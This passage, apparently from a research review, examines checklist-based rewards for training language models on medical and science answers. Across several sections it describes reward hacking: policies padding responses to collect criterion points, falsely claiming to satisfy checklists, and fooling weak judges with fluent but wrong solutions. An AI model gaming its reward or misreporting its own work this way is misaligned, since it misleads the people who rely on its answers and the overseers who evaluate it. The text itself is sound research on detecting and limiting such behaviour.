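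The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a larger comparison, in which NAVER, a South Korean technology company, trained a 31B medical model with a judge of the same size. Another model, Kimi-K3, wrote the criteria from each conversation alone, and the judge saw no reference answer. After 200 steps, the model trained on the weighted sum of criteria had higher standard HealthBench scores than the one trained on holistic judgment, but far lower scores after adjustment for length.

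| Test | Weighted sum | Checklist-guided overall score |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 56.2 | 50.5 |
| HealthBench Hard, adjusted for length | 3.8 | 31.9 |
| HealthBench Professional | 68.3 | 64.1 |
| HealthBench Professional, adjusted for length | 44.6 | 53.5 |

The policy trained on the sum wrote answers about twice as long as the other policy's and met more of the positive criteria in training (89.6% versus 72.9%). The NAVER team suggests that a judge stops raising its rating once another detail no longer affects its overall assessment, whereas the sum increases with every additional criterion met.

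GRPO makes this difference larger. Suppose four responses are equally good except that two mention a minor point worth 1/20 of the total checklist score. Dividing by the group's standard deviation turns that gap into advantages of 1 and −1, the same as if the responses had differed on the correct dose. If a judge instead rates all four 9 out of 10, their advantages are zero. The coarseness of the overall rating would be a weakness in a ranking test, but here it keeps the policy from learning to make trivial additions.

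The length-adjusted results depend on how heavily the adjustment penalizes length, and some of the extra material may have been useful to patients. But a fall from 56.2 to 3.8 means the sum's lead on the unadjusted test should not count as a win. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar advantage for the judge with 8B policies. Over three training runs, policies trained on an overall score averaged 47.6, while those trained on a weighted sum averaged 29.5.

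The NAVER team chose the guided score for this stage of training but returned to a weighted sum for the next and last stage. There, a model wrote new criteria during training after reading the policy's current responses alongside answers from four other models. This stage added 3.1 points on HealthBench Hard and 1.5 on HealthBench Professional, without adjustment for length, for the version of the policy that answers without a reasoning trace. The team did not compare the guided score with the weighted sum at that stage.

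### The choice of judge and the cost of judging

Training on a checklist-guided overall score can still make answers longer. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on such scores from different judges, using medical prompts and checklists released by Gunjal and colleagues. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the average response grew from 1,610 characters to 3,869. With gpt-oss-120b, 97% of responses reached the length limit, and the policy scored 20.8% on a HealthBench subset, compared with 26.6% for the untrained model. Adding a length penalty to the GPT-4o-mini training reduced the average response to 1,815 characters and raised the policy's score from 29.6% to 31.4%.

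The choice of judge also affected results on the full English-language part of HealthBench, where the length limit was much looser. With the same criteria and training method, training with five different judges produced policies that scored between 29.6% and 33.9%, compared with 25.7% before training. This 4.3-point spread is larger than the gain from criteria in three of the four rows of Gunjal and colleagues' comparison of judges. Results obtained with a single judge may therefore depend as much on that judge as on the kind of reward.

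Averaging the ratings of two judges did not solve the problem. Training with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the only judge led to a score of 29.6%, compared with 33.8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 alone and 30.7% for the average of the two. The score rose to 34.7% when the roughly 5% of responses on which the judges disagreed most were ignored. This fits the earlier evidence that model judges share many errors, which averaging cannot remove.

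Most of the HealthBench comparisons use one training run per reward, so small differences are uncertain. Gunjal and colleagues report 35.9% in one table and 37.2% in another for what appears to be the same set-up. This 1.3-point difference is nearly as large as the apparent benefit of dropping the importance labels, but much smaller than the 12-point gap between the plain rating and the best checklist-guided score. Gunjal and colleagues also tested each policy ten times on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, but this does not show how much the scores would change if they trained the policy again. Liu and colleagues repeated the training five times for that test, and the average score still ranged from 34.5% to 40.6% depending on the judge.

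The experiments also differ in how much judging they use. A plain rating and a checklist-guided overall score each take one call to the judge, so extra calls cannot explain the gains in Gunjal and colleagues' HealthBench table. RLCF takes 25 scores for every checklist question, so a five-question checklist uses 125 scores per response, compared with 25 for the plain judge. Grading the responses this way took 92 hours on a machine with eight GPUs, while training a policy took about three hours. Using five scores per question reduced grading to 40 hours and kept much of the benefit. Nobody gave the plain judge an equal amount of computation in another form, such as by asking it to reason at length or compare the responses directly.

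### Tests that are not checklists

The results are hardest to interpret when the final test is also a checklist. HealthBench gives points for separate criteria, as a summed checklist reward does, so a policy trained on that reward can do well by learning to cover many points, whether or not readers find its answers better. Testing with a different judge or new prompts does not remove this advantage. The same caution applies to the large increases in reward that Shen and colleagues report for their refined checklists, although their policies also improved on outside benchmarks.

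Gunjal and colleagues found that training with a checklist-guided overall score improved accuracy on GPQA-Diamond by up to 7% in relative terms, compared with training on a plain rating. This gain is much smaller than the 31% on HealthBench, but it cannot come from learning to satisfy a checklist in the test, because GPQA-Diamond's questions have known answers.

Two other studies tested policies without using criteria, though neither trained a comparison policy on an overall rating. Goel and colleagues asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare research plans from a 30B model before and after training. For each of 100 research goals, three of the experts compared the two plans, and they preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of judgments. Length is unlikely to explain the preference, since training penalized plans of more than 750 words.

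The experts' separate answers show that the reward had favored meeting requirements and thoroughness more than clarity and feasibility. They thought the trained model's plan met the stated requirements better in 77% of judgments and was more thorough in 73%, but they found it clearer to carry out in only 44% and more feasible in only 36%. The guidelines included efficient use of money and effort, but the grading model was poor at judging this.

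*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to rewrite users' questions as search queries and tested whether the searches found a document with the answer. One reward measured how high the useful documents ranked, with deductions for queries that were badly formed or strayed from the question. Another added a weighted checklist of four criteria, which the researchers drew from experts' comments on about 100 queries.

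Without the checklist, the trained model found an answer in the top three results 71.9% of the time, no better than searching with the user's original question. With the checklist, the figure rose to between 73.6% and 74.0%, and it hardly changed when the checklist's share of the reward increased from 15% to 45%. The share of GRPO groups with any difference in reward rose only from 41% to about 44%, so most of the improvement probably came from ranking responses better within groups whose rewards already differed, rather than from breaking ties.

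## What changes when a score becomes a target

Formulas usually predicted outcomes better than experts did, but in training, a fixed sum of criterion scores mostly did worse than a judge given the same criteria. This may be partly because a good predictor is not always a good incentive. Burgess's prisoners could not change their type of offense to raise their scores, and Einhorn's patients could not alter their biopsies. But each training update changes a policy's responses in whatever direction raises the reward.

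A score's validity depends on which model writes the responses. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy for the true reward as one that correlates with it under a particular base policy. That correlation can disappear as training moves the policy away from its starting point.

### One critical criterion and nine minor ones

Suppose a checklist has one critical criterion, such as giving the correct dose, and nine minor ones. Response A gives the correct dose and meets four of the minor criteria. Response B gives the wrong dose and meets all nine minor ones.

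| Response | Critical criterion | Minor criteria met | Score with unit weights | Score with a weight of 9 on the critical criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 4 | 5/10 = 0.50 | 13/18 = 0.72 |
| B | no | 9 | 9/10 = 0.90 | 9/18 = 0.50 |

B meets five more minor criteria than A, so A scores higher only if the critical criterion has a weight above 5. If that weight is 9, B ties with a response that gives the right dose and meets no other criterion.

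The choice between these weights can look unimportant on ordinary responses. Suppose an untrained policy writes 100 responses. Of these, 48 are careful and meet the critical criterion and seven minor ones, 48 are careless and meet only three minor ones, two are like A, and two are like B. The two scores have a correlation of 0.97 across these responses.

However, B has the highest plain count. Suppose each round of training on that count doubles a response type's relative frequency for every additional criterion it meets. After five rounds, responses like B have grown from 2% to 57% of the total, and nearly all the rest are the careful ones. B scores 0.90 on the plain count and 0.50 on the weighted score, while the careful response scores 0.80 and 0.89. The two scores rank these responses in opposite order, so their correlation is now almost −1. Before training, responses with the right dose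 also tended to meet more minor criteria, which made the weights nearly interchangeable, but training on the count removed that tendency.

The example assumes that the policy cannot write a response that meets all ten criteria, since such a response would win under either set of weights. The danger is therefore greatest when the critical criterion is hard to meet and the minor ones are easy. A large weight on the critical criterion does not help if every response in a GRPO group gets the dose wrong. The criterion then affects every score equally and cancels out, so training still moves the policy toward B.

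A checklist can be hacked even when every criterion is sensible and every verdict is correct. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) defines hacking as a property of the combined reward, not of any component. It occurs when the policy with the highest combined reward is actually worse than some policy with a lower one. Checking the criteria one at a time would not reveal it.

### Paying for the measurable part of a job

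Economists have studied the same problem in incentive pay. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from the debate over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and pay rises in a straight line with measured performance. Suppose that tests measure basic skills but not higher-order thinking. If the teacher puts some effort into both, the best strength of test-based pay is proportional to

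$$B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values to the school of slightly more effort on basic skills and on thinking, respectively. The fraction, which comes from the teacher's cost of effort, is the amount of effort on thinking that the teacher gives up for each extra unit on basic skills. If the values are 1 and 2 and the fraction is 0.6, the result is −0.2, so rewarding test scores does more harm than good, even if the tests measure basic skills perfectly. If teaching one skill makes it easier to teach the other, the fraction is negative, and the school should reward test scores more strongly.

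Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that, in an extreme case, the best linear contract is a fixed wage with no bonus. A building contractor's work, for example, has a measurable part, such as finishing on time, and a part that nobody can measure, such as attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. Both parts draw on the same effort, so any bonus for speed would pull all of it away from the details. The proof also assumes that the contractor will do some work without a bonus. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, likewise shows that pay based on something other than the employer's real objective generally gives imperfect incentives, even if the worker does not mind risk.

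A policy's closest equivalent to unpaid effort is what it learned before this stage of training, such as writing clearly. The incentive could be weakened by stopping training sooner or penalizing drift from the original model more heavily. Making the rewards smaller would not work under GRPO, which rescales them. The analogy applies only where listed and unlisted qualities compete. A policy that becomes better at medicine may give answers that improve on both.

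### Qualities missing from the list

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes what happens when a system optimizes an objective that includes only some of what people care about. Its example is a content recommendation service whose true value is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Because space and attention are limited, the squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective. The invented figures below show one path the optimization could take if no quantity can fall below zero.

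| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimization helps at first and then does harm. It helps because the service starts with too little revenue and engagement. If the process settles at a final state, every omitted quantity must be at its minimum, because otherwise the system could reduce an omitted quantity a little to increase a listed one.

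The main theorem states that if an omitted quantity can fall far enough, full optimization pushes the true value below any level one cares to name. This holds for any choice of listed quantities and any method of optimization, under these assumptions:

- More of each quantity is always better, but all of them use up a shared, limited resource.
- Changing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
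- The objective always rises when a listed quantity rises.

A response of limited length fits the first assumption fairly well, since each added detail takes up space or the reader's time. A checklist of yes/no criteria does not fit the third, because once a response meets every criterion, sacrificing anything else cannot raise its score. A checklist therefore limits the damage if it is short and easy, but comes closer to the theorem's conditions as it gets longer and harder.

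Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. One is to hold the omitted quantities fixed, which is difficult when nobody has listed them. Penalizing the policy for drifting from the original model is a crude way to do this. The other is to update the objective regularly so that it always includes the quantities that matter most at the time. Their guarantee for this remedy holds only if changes between updates are small and the system doesn't waste resources. The NAVER team did something similar in the last stage of training by having a model write new criteria after reading the policy's current responses.

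### When a weighted sum rewards real effort

*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) gives a more favorable result for sums. A student divides a fixed amount of effort between studying, cheating on a test and copying homework answers, and the teacher sees only the test and homework marks. In the simplest version, a unit of cheating adds 3 points to the test mark, a unit of copying adds 3 to the homework mark, and a unit of studying adds 2 to each.

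Suppose a student's grade is a weighted average of a test mark and a homework mark. A unit of effort spent studying raises both marks by 2 points, while the same effort spent cheating on the test or copying homework raises only that one mark, by 3 points. If the two marks count equally, studying raises the grade by 2 points and either trick raises it by 1.5. If the test counts for 80%, cheating raises the grade by 2.4 points, so the student cheats. Studying is the best choice as long as neither mark counts for more than two thirds of the grade.

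If cheating and copying added 5 points each, no weights would get the student to study. The student could match the marks from one unit of studying with 0.4 units of each trick, or 0.8 units of effort in total, and use the remaining 0.2 units to raise the marks further. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this kind of substitution is the only obstacle. They also prove that if any grading rule that never penalizes better marks can induce the desired effort, some weighted sum can too.

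The theorem supports weighted sums, but not unit weights specifically. The right weights depend on how easy each criterion is to fake, which may have little to do with its importance or how well it predicts quality. Equal weights are safe in the classroom but fail in the example with A and B. The model also assumes that marks rise smoothly with effort and that the teacher knows how each activity affects them. Scores on yes/no criteria jump instead, and a developer rarely knows which tricks a policy will learn.

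The result still suggests choosing criteria that the same real work can satisfy but that each take a separate trick to fake. Studying is the better choice because it raises both marks, while each trick raises only one. The bicarbonate checklist has three criteria that a single correct calculation can satisfy. This is double counting if the score is used for prediction, but it could be useful as an incentive if faking the three criteria takes three separate tricks.

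Kleinberg and Raghavan argue that keeping the rule secret is unreliable because people can infer it from the decisions it produces. A policy usually has no direct access to the checklist, but thousands of rewards reveal much of its contents. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends this research to people who only partly understand the rule.

### Accuracy among the best responses

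Optimization also changes which of a grader's mistakes matter. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) start from the ideal result of training with a penalty for drifting from the original policy. The trained policy multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, then rescales so the probabilities add up to 1. The highest-scoring responses therefore gain far more than the others.

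They assume that the true quality of the original model's responses is spread evenly from 0 to 1, that the grader's scores have the same spread, and that each score depends only on true quality. Let $q(u)$ be the true quality of a response with score $u$. The trained policy's average quality is then a weighted average over all scores, in which the weight $w(u)$ grows exponentially with the score:

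$$\int_0^1 w(u)\,q(u)\,du, \qquad w(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

The average quality is also the policy's *win rate*, the chance that its response beats one from the original model. The table shows the formula's results for three graders at two penalty strengths. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the original model.

| Grader | Win rate, β = 0.1 (KL 1.3) | Win rate, β = 0.02 (KL 2.9) |
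|---|---|---|
| Ranks everything correctly | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Reverses the order of the best 10% | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Reverses the order of the other 90% | 0.64 | 0.97 |

A grader that is right about only the best tenth of responses trains a poor policy under mild optimization, but under strong optimization it does better than a grader that is wrong about only that tenth. Zhang and colleagues conclude that errors among excellent responses cause most overoptimization, and that ranking roughly the top 40% correctly is enough for a nearly optimal result.

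The assumption that scores depend only on true quality rules out cases like B, a bad response that outscores equally bad ones. But the exponential term depends on the grader's score, so the responses the grader ranks highest matter most, whether or not they are good, and these include responses like B.

A checklist often cannot distinguish between strong responses. In one example, two answers correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes, and both scored 18 out of 20. Zhang and colleagues showed such pairs to GPT-4.1 and asked it to improve the checklist. For this pair, it added several criteria, including one that required urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

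They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO, using weighted sums from different versions of the checklists as the reward. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred each policy's response to one from Qwen3-8B, a stronger model, on medical prompts.

| Reward | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic reward model | 26.8% | 30.4% |
| Checklist written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 30.0% |
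| Refined with one pair of good responses | 22.4% | 29.1% |
| Refined with one pair of great responses | 26.5% | 31.6% |
| Refined with four pairs of great responses | 31.4% | 33.5% |
| Refined with four pairs from a diverse set of models | 34.4% | 35.1% |

The unrefined checklist did worse than the reward model, but the refined checklist did better. The reward model had learned from GPT-4.1's preferences between the untrained policy's responses. With refinement, the win rate began to fall at about 160 training steps instead of about 60, although the reward rose similarly in every run.

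Counting ties as errors, accuracy among strong responses rose from 40.3% to 47.9% with the diverse pairs. It was slightly higher, at 49.2%, with the four less diverse pairs, but these trained a worse policy, so accuracy among strong responses doesn't fully explain policy quality. Some of the gain may also come from knowledge that other models' responses added to the criteria. GPT-4.1 both wrote the criteria and judged the win rates, so the HealthBench gains are more convincing than the win rates.

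### Holistic scores are proxies too

Researchers measured the effects of optimizing against holistic scores years before checklists became common rewards. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), a large reward model played the role of human raters. Its "gold" scores labeled about 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller reward models learned from those labels. As a policy trained on a smaller model's score, the gold score first rose and then fell. It followed the curve

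$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. Larger reward models and more data raised the peak. In these experiments, a penalty for drift only stopped the process earlier, without improving the gold score at a given distance.

Gao and colleagues also explain why independent, normally distributed noise cannot produce such a fall by itself. If a score is true quality plus this kind of noise, each extra point of score brings an average gain in quality equal to the square of the score's validity, or about half a point when validity is 0.7. Optimization then raises quality less than it raises the score, but it never does harm. A fall requires a different kind of noise or systematic errors that the policy can exploit. Random errors in a checklist's verdicts are therefore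 less worrying than a missing criterion.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the same curve also fits methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model. Correcting for length did not solve the overoptimization problem and may have made it worse.

More preference data helps only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that the achievable gain grows roughly as

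$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons the reward model learns from and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the limit set by the data by only about 40%. Their experiments covered this range and fitted the predicted form closely, though they selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model instead of training a policy.

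Policies also exploit LLM judges that grade a response as a whole. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school mathematics problems, using a judge's confidence that the answer was correct as the reward. The judge had no access to the right answer. The share of answers the judge accepted rose in all 11 settings where Wang recorded it, but accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points. With one 3B judge, acceptance rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With a 1B judge, acceptance reached 100% and accuracy fell to 2%.

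Better judges were fooled less, but even the strongest, a 7B model, accepted a fluent solution that added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. Rewarding correct answers directly did raise the larger policy's accuracy, by 0.054. These judges are far weaker than current ones, and a criterion that stated the correct answer would have removed most of the difficulty of judging.

### Known gaps and unknown biases

The advantage of a checklist is that a developer can read it and, before training starts, look for a response like B, work out its score and change the weights. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the economic models of Holmstrom, Milgrom and Baker to AI systems, and argues that the structure of the performance measure is unusually transparent in these systems. A checklist is more transparent in this sense than a reward model.

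However, some biases of holistic judges are known. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examines which published tricks a policy learns to use against a particular judge, so that developers can screen judges before training. Developers can read a checklist to see what it rewards, but its most dangerous omissions may be things its writer never considered, which a holistic judge might still catch.

A checklist graded by an LLM judge can have both problems, since the judge may also be biased when grading each criterion. Separate verdicts at least show which criteria account for a rise in the reward, so people can check those verdicts on the policy's latest responses. The total can keep rising after true quality starts to fall, so it cannot show when training has begun to do harm.

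## Training runs in which the checklist score rose and quality fell

By late 2026, several groups had seen checklist scores diverge from an outside measure of quality during training. In the crudest cases, the policy learned to praise its own responses. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a policy that increasingly claimed to satisfy the checklist even when its responses lacked the required derivation or explanation. The original judge gave these responses 0.83, but the score fell to 0.42 when the judge had to quote supporting text and give no credit for such claims alone. By step 600, all eight responses received full marks on 41% of prompts, so the scores on those prompts no longer distinguished better responses from worse ones.

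*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) counted how often policies trained on different rewards claimed to have followed instructions. After training on a rubric-based reward called Rubric-ARM, one policy ended 133 of 541 responses with a summary or self-assessment, up from 10 before training, and 56 of those endings claimed that the response followed the instructions. No other policy in the study added such endings on a large scale. The policy trained on Rubric-ARM also failed 63% of the instructions about capitalization.

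A stricter judge can catch false claims of this kind, but it cannot help when every verdict is correct and the checklist is incomplete.

### Judge errors and checklist gaps

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two problems separately. Let $\hat R$ be the checklist score from the judge used in training, $R$ the score the response would get if every verdict were right, and $Q$ its real quality on the same scale. Then

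$$\hat R - Q = (\hat R - R) + (R - Q)$$

The first bracket is judge error, and the second is the gap between the checklist and quality. To estimate $R$, the researchers gave the same responses and checklists to a panel of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. To estimate $Q$, they had the same panel rate responses without the checklist. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a simpler model, in which a judge's score is true quality plus bias plus noise, and hacking is growth in the bias. That definition covers both brackets but does not separate them.

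Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO four times, once for each combination of prompt domain (medical or science) and judge (weak or strong). The reward was a weighted sum of the judge's yes/no verdicts. Before training, the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in each domain.

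### Credit that the panel rejects

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge now marked as met but had not marked as met 25 steps earlier. The *exploitation rate* is the share of this new credit that all three panel models reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

The sums run over all criteria on 300 test prompts. $N$ is 1 if the credit is new, $J$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it, and $w$ is the criterion's weight.

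| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical prompts with the weak judge, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The rate can rise because real improvement has slowed, even if wrong credits have not become more common. If 100 new credits include 39 wrong ones, the rate is 39%. If the policy later gains 39 wrong credits but only 21 correct ones, the rate is 65%.

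Other measurements show no further improvement in the second half of training with the weak judge. In medicine, the panel's checklist score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36, while the training judge's score kept rising. HealthBench scores rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, still well above the starting point. With the strong judge, they reached 31.9% and stayed close to that.

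The lower rates under the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, are harder to interpret because the panel models are about as accurate as the judge. Measured against human experts' labels, GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy, and the panel models scored between 79 and 81. GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. When the panel rejects credit that the strong judge gave, the panel may be wrong, although requiring all three models to agree reduces this risk.

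### Three kinds of wrong credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 wrote a sentence on why the judge had failed, and a smaller model sorted the sentences into categories. One real criterion requires a response to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, leading to hemodilution (a thinning of the blood). The table uses invented responses to show how a judge could wrongly mark this criterion as met in each of the three ways.

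| Kind of error | Share of cases | Response that does not meet the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Partial credit for a compound criterion | 36.0% | States that plasma increases more than red cells, but never mentions hemodilution |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | Mentions hemodilution, but leaves the reader to infer that plasma increases more than red cells |
| Matching the topic instead of the claim | 29.4% | States that total blood volume rises during pregnancy |

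The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the errors come from the task of checking criteria rather than from one model's blind spots. The proportions might also be similar because the same two models described and sorted all the errors.

Splitting compound criteria would address the largest category. The criterion above could become two, one about plasma and red cells and one about hemodilution, but each would then need its own weight.

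### The same judges with and without the checklist

On 500 prompts, the panel models compared responses from the medical policy trained with the strong judge with those of the untrained model. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the checklist, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they rated the responses without it. Excluding ties, the checklist favored the trained policy while the ratings without it favored the untrained model on 304 of 432 prompts.

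Without the checklist, each panel model rated both responses from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall. The averages were as follows.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
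| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The average response grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. Overall quality scores from all three models fell. The other runs showed the same pattern, with larger drops in quality under the weak judge. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong judge. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

On HealthBench prompts, overall quality fell by only 0.24 points, from 4.64 to 4.41. Mahmoud and colleagues link the weaker effect to HealthBench's checklists, which contain more criteria about things to avoid. Those criteria can help explain why judgments with and without a checklist agreed more often there (58.5% of prompts, compared with 27.8%), but not why quality fell less, because the policy was trained on other checklists and the models that rated quality saw none. The prompts themselves are a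 likelier reason, since responses to them became only 1.7 times as long.

### What the checklists paid for

Mahmoud and colleagues had a model sort the 12,956 criteria for the 500 prompts by what they check. *Presence criteria*, which reward a response for containing something, carried 90.2% of the weight. *Absence criteria*, which require a response to be free of errors or other faults, carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

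Safety disclaimers improved most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. They carried 8.4% of the weight, so this change added about 2.9 points to a score out of 100. The criteria that check a response for false statements carried only 3.6% of the weight, so a policy that failed all of them would lose at most 3.6 points. Criteria that require particular facts reward accuracy on those facts, but they don't penalize a response for adding a false claim about something else.

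The untrained model scored 0.75 on the medical checklists when its prompt included the criteria and 0.25 when it did not. It could already write most of the content on the checklists, but without the criteria, its prompt did not specify which points would be scored. Covering more points can raise the expected score in that situation, which may explain why the policy wrote more.

This explanation fits the theory of omitted qualities, since conciseness was largely missing from the reward and fell the most, but the evidence is correlational. Across checkpoints for the same prompt, responses that met more presence criteria were longer (correlation 0.53), while the number of absence criteria met was unrelated to length. Many things change together during training, and nobody retrained the policy with more weight on absence criteria to test whether quality would still fall. Each of the four runs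 was done only once.

Meeting more presence criteria was less strongly linked to false statements than to length. It had a correlation of 0.20 with the number of incorrect claims but almost none (−0.01) with the share of claims that were incorrect, so the extra errors may come mostly from making more claims. The instructions based the factual correctness rating on the number of errors: one or two meant a 5, and three or four meant a 3. A response three times as long with the same error rate would therefore score lower. It may also be worse for a patient, who could act on any of its errors, though it would contain three times as many correct statements.

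### Would people agree?

The panel models that rated responses without the checklist also have biases. Model judges usually favor long responses, so an ordinary length bias cannot explain why they preferred the short ones here. But their instructions favored shorter responses. The models were told to treat conciseness as one of the five qualities and to score a response with many items, several of them wrong, below a shorter one that is fully accurate. The ratings show that the trained policy did badly by that standard, but a reader who wants thorough coverage might use a different one.

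Human ratings would help, but people have mostly rated other policies, and more favorably. In the study by Goel and colleagues, experts preferred the trained model's research plans in 70% of judgments. They were unanimous for the trained model on 31 goals and for the untrained one on only two. But they rated the policy from step 100, before hacking became visible. The researchers chose that policy because a stronger judge's score began to diverge from the training judge's score at around step 120, and later plans contained more superfluous detail. A 750-word limit also prevented the growth in length that Mahmoud and colleagues saw.

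In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a human annotator preferred the trained policy's answer on 72 of 100 science questions and the untrained model's on six. But the annotator could see the reference answer and the titles of the criteria, so these preferences are closer to a human checklist score than to a holistic judgment.

These studies show that training on a checklist can produce answers that people prefer. Neither included human ratings of a policy that model judges had preferred with the checklist and rejected without it, so they don't test that reversal.

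### Leaving out criteria at random

One remedy, from *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), is to remove a random part of each checklist from the reward at every training step. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. The method needs no extra calls to the judge.

The idea is to make it harder to profit from a trick that satisfies only one criterion. Let $\delta_k$ be a response's lead over its group on criterion $k$, and $f$ the probability of leaving a criterion out. Before GRPO rescales the rewards, the response's total lead shrinks on average by the factor $1-f$, and its variance is

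$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

Suppose one response leads by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. With $f = 0.5$, both lead by 2 points on average, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first and 1 for the second, so the signal favoring the broadly better response is steadier. Because the averages are equal, dropout would at most slow the learning of a trick. The researchers offer the argument only as motivation.

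The Qwen3 models trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded their responses to separate test prompts every 20 steps. With all criteria in place, the 8B medical policy's score from Claude peaked at about step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same responses rose to 72%. The table shows Claude's scores for the 8B policies, with late scores averaged over steps 400 to 600.

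| Criteria left out | Medicine, best | Medicine, late | Science, best | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

In science, dropout raised the late score by up to 7 points, but even with half the criteria left out, it was still 12.4 points below the peak. Training with every criterion and stopping at the peak would give a policy that scored 67.5, about 10 points above the late average with dropout.

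The medical gains could be due to chance. The researchers ran one medical setting twice, a 4B policy with half the criteria left out, and got late scores of 26.2 and 23.1. The same policy scored 23.2 with no criteria left out. For the 8B medical policy, leaving out 60% of the criteria gave a late score of 27.7, slightly worse than leaving out none. A rival method, which gives more weight to criteria that only some responses in the group meet, did worst at 27.0.

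Random omission works less well when several criteria repeat one requirement, as the three items about the same calculation did on the bicarbonate checklist. If each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three disappear only one time in eight. *Block dropout* groups criteria with similar wording and removes each group as a unit, so the requirement disappears half the time. It raised late scores by 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout. The largest gain was in the 4B medical setting, where ordinary dropout had scored 1.1 points higher in an earlier pair of runs.

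Dropout also cannot add a criterion that the checklist lacks. Claude graded the responses with checklists, though not the ones used in training, so the experiment mostly tests for judge error. It does not show whether a judge without a checklist would prefer the resulting policy to the untrained model.

### Knowing when to stop

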